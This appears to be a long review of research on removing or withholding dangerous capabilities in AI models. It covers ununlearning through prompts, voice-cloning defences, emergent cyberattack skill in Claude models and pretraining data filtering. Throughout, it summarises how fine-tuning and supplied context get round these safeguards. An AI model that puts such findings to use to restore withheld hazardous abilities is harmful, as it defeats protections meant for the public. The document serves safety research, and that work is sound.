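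The product could do fairly well without the model's ability to imitate examples, but not without its ability to use a document in the prompt. GPT-3 scored only seven points lower on the trivia test without examples. On a test of questions about a passage, it scored 81.5 out of 100 with no examples, which it could hardly have done without using the passage. People now routinely ask models to summarise reports or answer from search results, and a model that ignored supplied text would be useless for this.

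The premise about supplied content is the least certain, because it doesn't specify how much the user has to supply. Someone who must provide complete instructions gains little from a model that repeats them. The argument is more worrying if the model can work out the rest from a short description.

### Putting forgotten knowledge back

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a description can be enough. They use the title word for bringing removed or never-learned knowledge into a model through its prompt. Let M be the original model, M′ the model after unlearning, x a request on the forbidden subject, and c some context that the user adds. Ununlearning succeeds if

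M′(c + x) ≈ M(x)

so that the edited model with the added context responds much as the original did without it.

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It knows six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developer deletes the concept of a tiger perfectly, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. So a user can describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it. Deleting "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model would no longer understand zebras.

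Perfect unlearning doesn't help, because the same thing would happen with a model that had never seen any text about tigers. Under the retraining standard, such a model is the best possible result of unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to keep a model from producing certain content also have to filter its inputs and outputs. They don't apply this argument to privacy, where the aim is to erase a person's data rather than to prevent a particular use of the model.

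They don't expect filters to solve the problem completely, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Teaching the model that some subjects are off limits also has drawbacks, because developers have to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user may learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

*UnUnlearning* is a position paper with no experiments, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how often it would occur. That depends on how well the model reasons and how much of the forbidden subject follows from what it still knows. The definition of a tiger is short and complete, but much of experimental biology isn't like this, because nobody can deduce from general principles which of several laboratory procedures worked. A user would have to find that information and put it in the prompt. However, models reason much better now than in 2024, so they can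 probably do more with a partial description.

### The open-book experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested the easier case, in which the prompt contains the answer. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the collection WMDP provides for unlearning, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert should know the answer without the abstract, while a non-expert should find the question hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They gave each model the test twice, once without the abstracts ("closed-book") and once with them ("open-book").

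The filtered models did well on the open-book test because they could use facts supplied in the prompt, even though their pretraining data had left out most text of this kind. With circuit breaking added, the models were less likely to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. The two defences therefore block different routes to dangerous knowledge, since filtering keeps it out of the weights and circuit breaking interferes with the model's use of it in the prompt.

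None of the defences, including the combination, worked when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts. This is unsurprising, since fine-tuning easily undoes circuit breaking and the filtered models never had any protection against a supplied passage. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so neither defence prevents it from using supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the danger is probably limited where a model depends on search, because a person could use the same search tool directly. This is convincing for their own questions, which anyone could answer from the abstract, but less so when the material is long, technical or spread over many sources, since a model might then save the user much work by combining and explaining it. Bogen and colleagues' point about a user who already has a recipe but is stuck on one difficult step applies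 here too. The open-book test measures whether a model can find a stated fact in a short text, so it can't show how much a model would help with a longer task.

For a closed model, the ability to use supplied text could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when serving trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, while other users would get answers from the same model without that knowledge. The developer could grant or withdraw access to the database without retraining the model.

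### Unlearning that also blocks reading

Methods other than circuit breaking can also stop a model from using supplied facts. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They asked the edited models about the forgotten authors, first without and then with the correct answer in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at using the answer. In Gemma-2B-IT, the smaller of the two models, performance with the answer supplied fell by 15.5% to 100%.

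In one case, the prompt explained how an author worked his native Kuwait into his writing, and the question was how he did so. Five of the six edited models got it wrong. The one edited with RMU repeated a single word fragment.

Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect, because they have in mind protected but harmless content, such as a book chapter or a customer's own records. A company may have to erase a customer's data from its model, but the customer should still be able to paste in a document and ask about it. Their remedy adds a third term to the usual forget and retain terms:

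C = average of KL( p(· | q, c) ‖ p₀(· | q, c) )

Here q is a question, c is the supplied text, and p and p₀ are the predictions of the edited and original models. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' predictions differ. Keeping C small makes the edited model respond like the original when the answer is in the prompt, while the forget term still suppresses answers from memory.

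The table gives the quality of the answers as another language model scored them, from 0 to 1, before and after adding this term.

| Model and method | From memory (lower is better) | With the answer supplied (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |

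With RMU, the models could use the facts again but recalled almost none of them. With NPO, a little of the forgotten knowledge came back. General performance barely changed in any of the four cases. The supplied text helped less when it was long, noisy or contradictory.

These results complicate the first two premises. The general ability to learn from a prompt is shared, but a developer can still block its use on one subject without ruining the model. The RMU version of Gemma that couldn't use any supplied fact about the forgotten authors had a model utility of 0.60, slightly higher than the repaired version's 0.57. A developer worried about weapons might therefore want the behaviour that Peng and colleagues set out to repair.

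Using RMU to block the use of supplied text has two problems. Łucki and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning can reverse RMU. The method may also block too much when a subject lacks the sharp boundaries that invented authors have. If a developer used it to block hazardous virology, a doctor who pasted in a paper on a related virus might get gibberish. The block is therefore most practical for a narrow subject in a closed model, where outsiders cannot fine-tune it away.

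### Copying a voice

Voice imitation is a harder case because there is no dangerous subject to block. Modern text-to-speech systems can take a recording as short as three seconds as a prompt and read any text aloud in the speaker's voice. They can copy people who weren't in their training data, so a developer can't prevent imitation by leaving out particular recordings.

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They trained their own copy of VoiceBox, an existing voice model, and chose ten speakers from the training data for it to forget. They then retrained a second model from scratch without those speakers, which is perfect unlearning by the retraining standard, and tried several other methods that needed less compute. A separate program scored how closely the generated speech resembled the speaker in the prompt.

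| Similarity to the speaker in the prompt | Ten speakers to forget | Speakers outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Retrained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |

The model retrained without recordings of the ten speakers still copied their voices nearly as well as the original did. The experiment supports Shumailov and colleagues' theoretical argument, since the prompt supplied everything that retraining had removed. Gradient ascent lowered voice similarity for all speakers and more than doubled the rate of wrong words.

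Teacher-guided unlearning, Kim and colleagues' own method, worked much better. It trains the model to respond to a recording of any of the ten speakers by imitating what the original model produces from the text alone, which comes out in a different voice each time. This variation is deliberate, because if the model always shifted the voice in the same way, someone could shift it back. A score of 0.169 is about what real recordings of two different people get. The model could still copy other voices, and the method also worked on a speaker who was not in the original training data.

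However, it requires more training for every new request. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, applied it to F5-TTS, an openly available voice model. This took 430 hours on two graphics processors, and similarity fell only from 0.657 to 0.510. Their alternative requires no training and only one recording of the person who has opted out. The software averages the model's activations over 30 other speakers, compares this average with the activations for that person, and subtracts much of the difference while the model is running. For people outside the training data, the method lowered similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, while the rate of wrong words rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. A score of 0.488 still indicates a noticeable resemblance, although the scores in the two papers aren't strictly comparable.

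Both methods protect only people whose voices the developer already has on file, and most victims of impersonation will never have asked for protection. Kim and colleagues point out that protecting one person could prevent others with similar voices from using the system. Banning voice generation altogether would avoid these problems, but as Lee and colleagues note, it would take away a technology that many people depend on for accessibility.

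OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-4o, a model that could hear and produce speech, by allowing only a few approved voices instead of listing forbidden ones. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model could generate a voice from a short clip, and in rare cases it imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained it to speak in preset voices recorded with actors. A separate classifier checked the output as the model produced it and cut it off if the voice didn't match the chosen preset. This protects even people OpenAI has never heard of, because the classifier only has to recognise the approved voices.

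In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 4 or 5% of the conversations it flagged were false alarms. That share would be higher in ordinary use if real deviations are much rarer there than in the tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might cut off too many conversations in languages other than English. The model still sometimes copied voices, and OpenAI relied on the classifier to stop it.

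OpenAI has kept this design in its newer models. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) states that it uses predefined voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards against imitating real people. Later that month, OpenAI began adding a watermark to supported audio, which helps people identify synthetic speech but doesn't prevent anyone from making it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes software that checks both sides of a conversation live and can interrupt the model or end the call. Testers also tried the model without these outer defences and found that it still complied with OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation. This finding concerns the model's propensity, and OpenAI gives no success rate for it.

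OpenAI now offers this capability as a product. According to its guide to custom voices, approved business customers can create a voice from a sample of no more than 60 seconds and use it with GPT-Live. The speaker must also record a fixed sentence of consent, and the system rejects the request if the two recordings don't match. Each organisation can create up to 20 voices. When OpenAI opened GPT-Live to outside developers in September, it offered them a wider choice of ready-made voices but limited custom voices to eligible customers who apply, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

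OpenAI can sell voice copying to some customers and withhold it from others because the control is built into the service rather than the model. The same control would not work for a model like F5-TTS, which anyone can download and run without asking the speaker for consent.

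## Dangerous skills built from ordinary ones: the case of cyberattack

Copying a voice is the same task for a model whether or not the speaker has consented, so a developer can't remove only the harmful use. Cyberattack poses the same problem on a larger scale, since a model attacks software mostly with abilities that programmers also want, such as reading and testing code.

### Dangerous facts and composed skills

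A dangerous fact often appears in only a few documents. The details of one known flaw in a web server, for example, may be in a security notice, the record of the repair and a few articles. A developer who wants to remove that fact from a model can at least try to list the documents.

No such list exists for a skill built from more general ones. To attack a program that nobody has attacked before, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unusual input, write small tests and follow a plan over many steps. It can learn all of these skills from ordinary software development.

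Barez and colleagues rank these cases by how hard it is to trace an ability to its source. The effect of particular training examples is the easiest to trace and remove. General knowledge spread over many examples is harder, and knowledge that is safe in some contexts and dangerous in others is harder still. Abilities that arise when several basic skills combine are the hardest, because no particular examples taught them. Most hazards involve a mixture of these cases, though biological weapons depend more on specialised facts than cyberattacks do.

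### Finding, repairing and exploiting a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its owner doesn't want, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether its Claude models can find vulnerabilities. The model receives a program and its source code in an isolated environment, with a short request to look for a flaw. It typically reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, runs the program to check and writes a report. A programmer investigating a customer's complaint would do much the same.

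Claude Mythos Preview found one flaw this way that had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. The program numbers the sections of each video frame with a counter that can go very high, but stores the numbers in a table whose entries can't exceed 65,535. Real videos use only a handful of sections per frame, so the mismatch normally does no harm, and both human reviewers and automated testing had missed it. Spotting it takes careful reading, and a programmer who understands the mismatch also has a good idea of how to fix it.

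After diagnosing a flaw, a defender changes the code and checks that nothing else breaks, while an attacker has to turn the flaw into control over the program, often by combining it with other flaws and getting past built-in protections. Carlini and colleagues thought this would be difficult with the FFmpeg flaw. But the extra work is still programming and reasoning, and defenders sometimes do it too, because a working exploit is good evidence that a flaw is serious.

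### How Mythos Preview acquired its skill

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited its release because of the model's ability to attack software. According to Carlini and colleagues, the company had not explicitly trained it for this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model much better at repairing vulnerabilities.

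The change from earlier models was abrupt. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Another test covered about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten fully patched targets, gaining full control over what the program does next.

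Memory can't explain all of this, because Mythos Preview also found flaws that nobody had known about. A forget set used for unlearning could contain every published vulnerability and still include none of these new ones.

Anthropic, the developer of Mythos Preview, says the model was "not explicitly trained" for cyberattack. This means that Anthropic didn't aim its training at cyberattack, but the training data may well have described many exploits. Ordinary web text can include a great deal of security writing, and training a model to write code also teaches it about bugs.

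Evidence from outside Anthropic fits the view that attack skills grow out of ordinary ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, at a time when cyber scores were already rising quickly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete the Institute's simulated attack on a company network. The Decoder reported that the Institute sees attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A comparable model from a second developer makes it less likely that the skill came from something peculiar to Anthropic's training.

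### Attempts to hold the skill back

While training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released later in April, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to reduce them more than its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was less skilled at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so comparing the two doesn't show how much came from these efforts. Measuring their effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without these efforts.

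Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July 2026, states that the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still got substantially better at them as it became more capable overall.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the model with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview that only trusted partners can use without cyber safeguards. Anthropic turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect what the models can do.

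ExploitBench uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, which reveals where the flaw is, and has to build an exploit. Automatic checks award up to 16 points for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. Anthropic gave each model five attempts per vulnerability under two conditions. In one, the model could stop at any point, and in the other, the software prompted it to continue until it had used all 300 turns.

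The other tests measure different parts of an attack. OSS-Fuzz, a newer version of the five-level test above, gives the model about 830 entry points into real programs with no hint of where a flaw might be. The Firefox test starts from known crashes and leaves out some of the browser's protections. CyScenarioBench, built by the company Irregular, simulates operations with many stages that depend on one another, and Anthropic used nine of its scenarios.

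| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average points out of 16 (with urging) | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits (both conditions) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any crash that counts | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
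| Firefox, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The ExploitBench totals count successful attempts, and one vulnerability can account for several. Opus 5 succeeded three-quarters as often as Mythos 5, but it may have exploited more or fewer than three-quarters as many vulnerabilities.

The most informative comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because Anthropic avoided cyber training for both. Full exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on Firefox. Sonnet 5, a less capable model from June, produced none on ExploitBench. Anthropic had not optimised it for cyber tasks either, and thought any cyber skill it had probably came from its general capabilities. Leaving out targeted training clearly didn't keep the skill low in Opus 5. Removing all security-related text from pretraining might have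 done more, but neither Opus model was trained that way.

### Could a developer withhold the last steps?

The comparison with Mythos 5 is more encouraging. Opus 5 was almost as good at finding flaws but much less likely to turn them into complete exploits. Perhaps general training teaches a model to find flaws, while the last steps of an attack need specialised training that a developer can leave out. If so, programmers could use the model to check their code, while attackers would get less from it.

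Other evidence is consistent with this idea. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that every model tested on ExploitBench could trigger the vulnerabilities, but only models since Opus 4.6 had made any progress towards an exploit inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that isolates the code V8 runs. Anthropic called escaping the sandbox the next "capability cliff". The research group Epoch AI also distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, and notes that an attacker needs to do both. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

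Mythos 5 is better than Opus 5 at writing exploits, apparently because of something more specific than general ability. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5 at 159.5, with widely overlapping margins of error.

The missing cyber training is one possible cause, but the models differ in other ways. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, the public version of the model behind Mythos 5, so it may be smaller. The two models may also have learned from different data. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 to general improvements, so a large lead in exploitation can apparently arise without targeted training. A convincing test would compare two models of the same size, with the same data and training except for the cyber tasks.

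A sharp drop between stages doesn't have to mean that the later stage needs a special skill. Suppose an exploit takes n steps in a row and a model completes each with probability p. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each, its chance of finishing is

P(full exploit) = pⁿ

If an exploit takes 12 steps, a model that completes each step 70% of the time finishes about 1% of its exploits. At 90% per step it finishes 28%, and at 97% it finishes 69%. These figures are invented, and real models can retry a failed step, but they show how a modest gain in general reliability could look like a sudden new skill. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the average ExploitBench score less than doubled, while the number of full exploits rose almost fiftyfold. That jump is therefore weak evidence of specialised training.

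Many attacks don't require a new exploit. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. In the results, which Anthropic reproduced, the model completed an attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. On a network with basic security measures, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one further than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, but it completed fewer steps on average. The Institute judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once inside. The simulations had no active defenders, so they probably overstate what the models could do to a well-run company. They still suggest that a model's weakness at developing exploits does little to protect a badly maintained network.

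The Mythos models also lost their advantage within two months of Opus 5's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the new model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Mythos 5.1 had substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's tests. If Anthropic again avoided cyber training for Opus 5.5, general progress must have supplied most of what Opus 5 lacked. If Anthropic did use cyber training, we can't tell from this result whether the last steps need special training.

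Anthropic allowed everyone to use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, but added filters that block requests to write exploits. It didn't rely on the model's weaker skill at writing exploits to make it safe, and that weakness was at most an extra layer of protection.

### Rebuilding a removed skill

Even if a developer removes the attack skill after training, Barez and colleagues think that the model could rebuild it from harmless programming knowledge. They apply the same argument to chemistry, where a model that has lost one route for making a harmful substance might find another that uses different materials.

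The model rebuilds the removed skill by reasoning from its remaining knowledge of programming. Unlike the recovery seen in the fine-tuning experiments, this requires no leftover trace of the skill, and the user doesn't have to train the model or know how the attack works.

Barez and colleagues make this argument without an experiment that demonstrates it. Claude Opus 5 provides some support, since it developed much of its attack skill without targeted training. A model that lost the skill but kept its programming and reasoning would still have many of the same ingredients. However, Opus 5 had a whole training run in which to combine them, while the other model would have to do so during a single task. Finding unknown flaws is closer to what Barez and colleagues describe, because the model has to work out something during the task that it has not read in any document. This is better evidence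 that a model could rebuild the ability to find flaws than that it could rebuild specialised exploit techniques.

How much removed knowledge a model can rebuild also depends on how well it reasons. Removing a set of exploit techniques might be enough for a weak model that could not invent them, but a stronger model might rediscover them. Removing the same knowledge may therefore work on one generation of models and fail on the next.

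A withheld last step could also be easy to restore. Small adapters were enough to add the missing skill in Marosi and Antal's chess experiments. If exploit development works similarly, someone who can fine-tune a capable coding model might add the missing step with modest effort. Withholding it would then help mainly with closed models, whose developers can inspect any fine-tuning.

Barez and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a model can regain a removed ability by indirect means, and whether its remaining knowledge combines into something harmful. For cyberattack, this means giving the edited model whole tasks, such as those in ExploitBench, and enough time to work on them, rather than only quizzing it about security. The evaluation should also test whether the model can still repair flaws, because a developer could always prevent it from rebuilding the ability by damaging its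 programming skill in general. Barez and colleagues also expect developers to redefine what they want removed several times, as new forms of the harmful ability are discovered.

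## Keeping a capability from forming during pretraining

Once a model has learned a capability in pretraining, later edits rarely remove it from the weights. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by leaving out documents, hiding individual words, or training the model against a subject while it learns everything else. As with unlearning, the main test is tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to restore the capability.

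### Filtering documents

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter for biological threats in two stages. For the first, they had a Llama model read 15,231 papers on hazardous biology and list scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. They kept the 6,178 terms for which hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of appearances in their biology collection. The software flags any document that contains two or more of these terms. Because this is a plain text search, it took little compute to run on about 410 million documents, and it left more than 91% of them unflagged.

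In the second stage, a classifier reads the flagged documents and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. Some were papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that the classifier would recognise the subject outside scientific journals. The researchers set the cut-off at about 1% because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping hazardous ones. Running both stages on all the data took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

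The keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A published sample of the list includes "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which are common in ordinary medical writing. The classifier is meant to identify these harmless documents so they can be kept. O'Brien and colleagues didn't use it in their strong filter, which deleted everything the keywords flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9% in a final phase on higher-quality text. Their weak filter used the classifier only in the final phase, where it reduced deletions to 5% of documents.

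O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. On the version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer options, the unfiltered model scored 36%, while the models trained with the strong and weak filters scored 24% and 27%, about the level of guessing. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score from 44.9% to 43.2%, and the weak one left it almost unchanged. These MMLU scores are weak evidence of how well the models know specialised but harmless immunology or virology, where the filters deleted the most text. They acknowledge that losing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

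Researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers that the filter had removed. The attack ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models resisted it throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards added after pretraining.

A milder test is better evidence that the knowledge was absent. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. Unrelated training can expose knowledge that a safeguard suppresses, as it did with RMU, but it can't teach a model facts it never learned.

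O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false biology, reasoning that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect details and mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. This didn't help on most tests, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false papers taught them the vocabulary, which made them better at guessing.

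The filter doesn't stop a model from using hazardous facts in its prompt, as the open-book test showed. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could easily run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get. Their own attack used a ready-made collection of papers, but someone seeking truly dangerous material would have to find or write it.

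### Filtering tokens

Filtering pretraining data by whole documents is imprecise, because one document can mix dangerous and harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English pages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring knowledge to protect. Only about 23% of the documents in their web collection contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in documents that a classifier marked as medical were not medical. A document filter therefore misses many stray medical passages and discards a lot of useful text.

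Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead. They first found examples of medical tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features. They picked 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

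This procedure was too slow to run on a whole pretraining dataset, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier uses the text before and after each word, because a word such as "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security depending on the context.

During pretraining, they used the labels in one of two ways. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. If M is the set of medical tokens, the training loss leaves them out of the sum:

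L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for every token xₜ not in M

With removal, the software also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. The model never sees the token, but the surrounding sentences have gaps.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

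For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. The 7,000-fold figure probably relies on extending a trend line below the smallest model tested, which had 61 million parameters. Training computation for these models grows roughly with the square of their size, so a model trained with a 7,000th of the largest model's computation would have only about 22 million.

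The slowdown measures how well a model predicts medical text, so Rathi and Radford also tested whether the models could answer medical questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects.

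When Rathi and Radford flipped some token labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more text, since a large model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but this lowers performance somewhat on all subjects. Methods that concentrate knowledge of a subject in removable parts of the network are meant to cope better with labelling errors. Filtering also has to start early, since leaving it out for the first 40% of pretraining made it about ten times less effective.

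When fine-tuned on medical papers, the largest model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text to match the unfiltered model as one edited with RMU did. The largest model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. Document filtering therefore has a much smaller lead over unlearning here than in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

### Training against the subject

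Filtering wastes the deleted documents, which could serve as examples of what not to learn. Glarou and Jaggi use them this way in DETER, again with medicine as the stand-in. They rank the documents by medical content, delete the top 20% of the collection (measured in tokens), and pretrain on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the deleted text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

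ordinary step: θ ← θ − η ∇L(kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη ∇L(medical text)

where θ is the model's weights, η is the step size, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and c makes the suppression steps larger. They set c to 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

Gradient ascent on a finished model often ruins it. Here, ordinary pretraining continues between the suppression steps and can repair most of the damage to other subjects, which may be why such a simple method works. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

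| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER multiplied the fine-tuning needed to relearn medicine by about 20. If the filtered model is treated as equivalent to one that never learned medicine, the relearning cost ratio is also about 20. A ratio this far above 1 suggests that DETER makes medicine harder to learn, in addition to keeping it out of the model during pretraining. Performance on biology fell somewhat more than with document filtering alone, but less than with token filtering at this size.

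Training algorithms keep running averages of past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for the two kinds of step. When they shared the averages in a small model, the loss on medical papers rose by 11 instead of 0.5, but the loss on biology also rose by more than 25. Nearly all of the apparent extra suppression disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

Classifier errors can do more harm in DETER than in filtering alone, because a harmless document flagged by mistake may be removed from the normal training data and the model may also be trained against it. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used a stricter cut-off for the suppression text, and about 94% of the documents above it were medical. They haven't tested how much worse the method performs with a less accurate classifier.

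Every model in the study eventually caught up with the unfiltered one. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training on that much takes one H100 chip about a minute. DETER's advantage on medical questions also shrank during a longer attack, and by the end its two largest models did about as well as models with token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi present DETER as a way to make a subject harder to learn, and they haven't yet combined it with token filtering.

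### Filtering in protein models

The experiments so far used medicine or test questions as stand-ins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (October 2026) filtered data closer to a real hazard. They worked with ESM-2, a design for models that learn from proteins instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The model learns by filling in hidden letters, and researchers use it to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and some already leave viral data out of training as a precaution.

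Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broad filters made the models worse at viral proteins but left their ability to fill in hidden letters of other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins.

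These averages combine very different results across virus families. In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses accounted for most of the damage to viral predictions, probably because the unfiltered model had learned that family best. The filter made almost no difference to mutation predictions in some other families, where the unfiltered model had little ability to begin with.

When fine-tuned on the missing proteins, the filtered models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts within 1.4 billion tokens. This fine-tuning cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model, and it slightly worsened performance on other proteins. The largest filtered model also improved at predicting viral mutations after fine-tuning only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, though an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning stayed well ahead.

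Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering selectively weakens these models but isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. Their price excludes collecting the protein sequences, which is reasonable because most are public. They trained each model only once and for less time than the original ESM-2 models, and longer training would probably have widened the gap that filtering produced. Their tests measure prediction, and nobody has established how changes in these scores relate to public danger.

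### Why the durability figures disagree

According to O'Brien and colleagues, document filtering resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, fine-tuning overcame it after 0.10 million tokens. The figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Study | Largest model | Subject withheld | What the researchers measured | Fine-tuning tokens |
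|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biological threats | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Still resisting at 305 million, when the attack ended |
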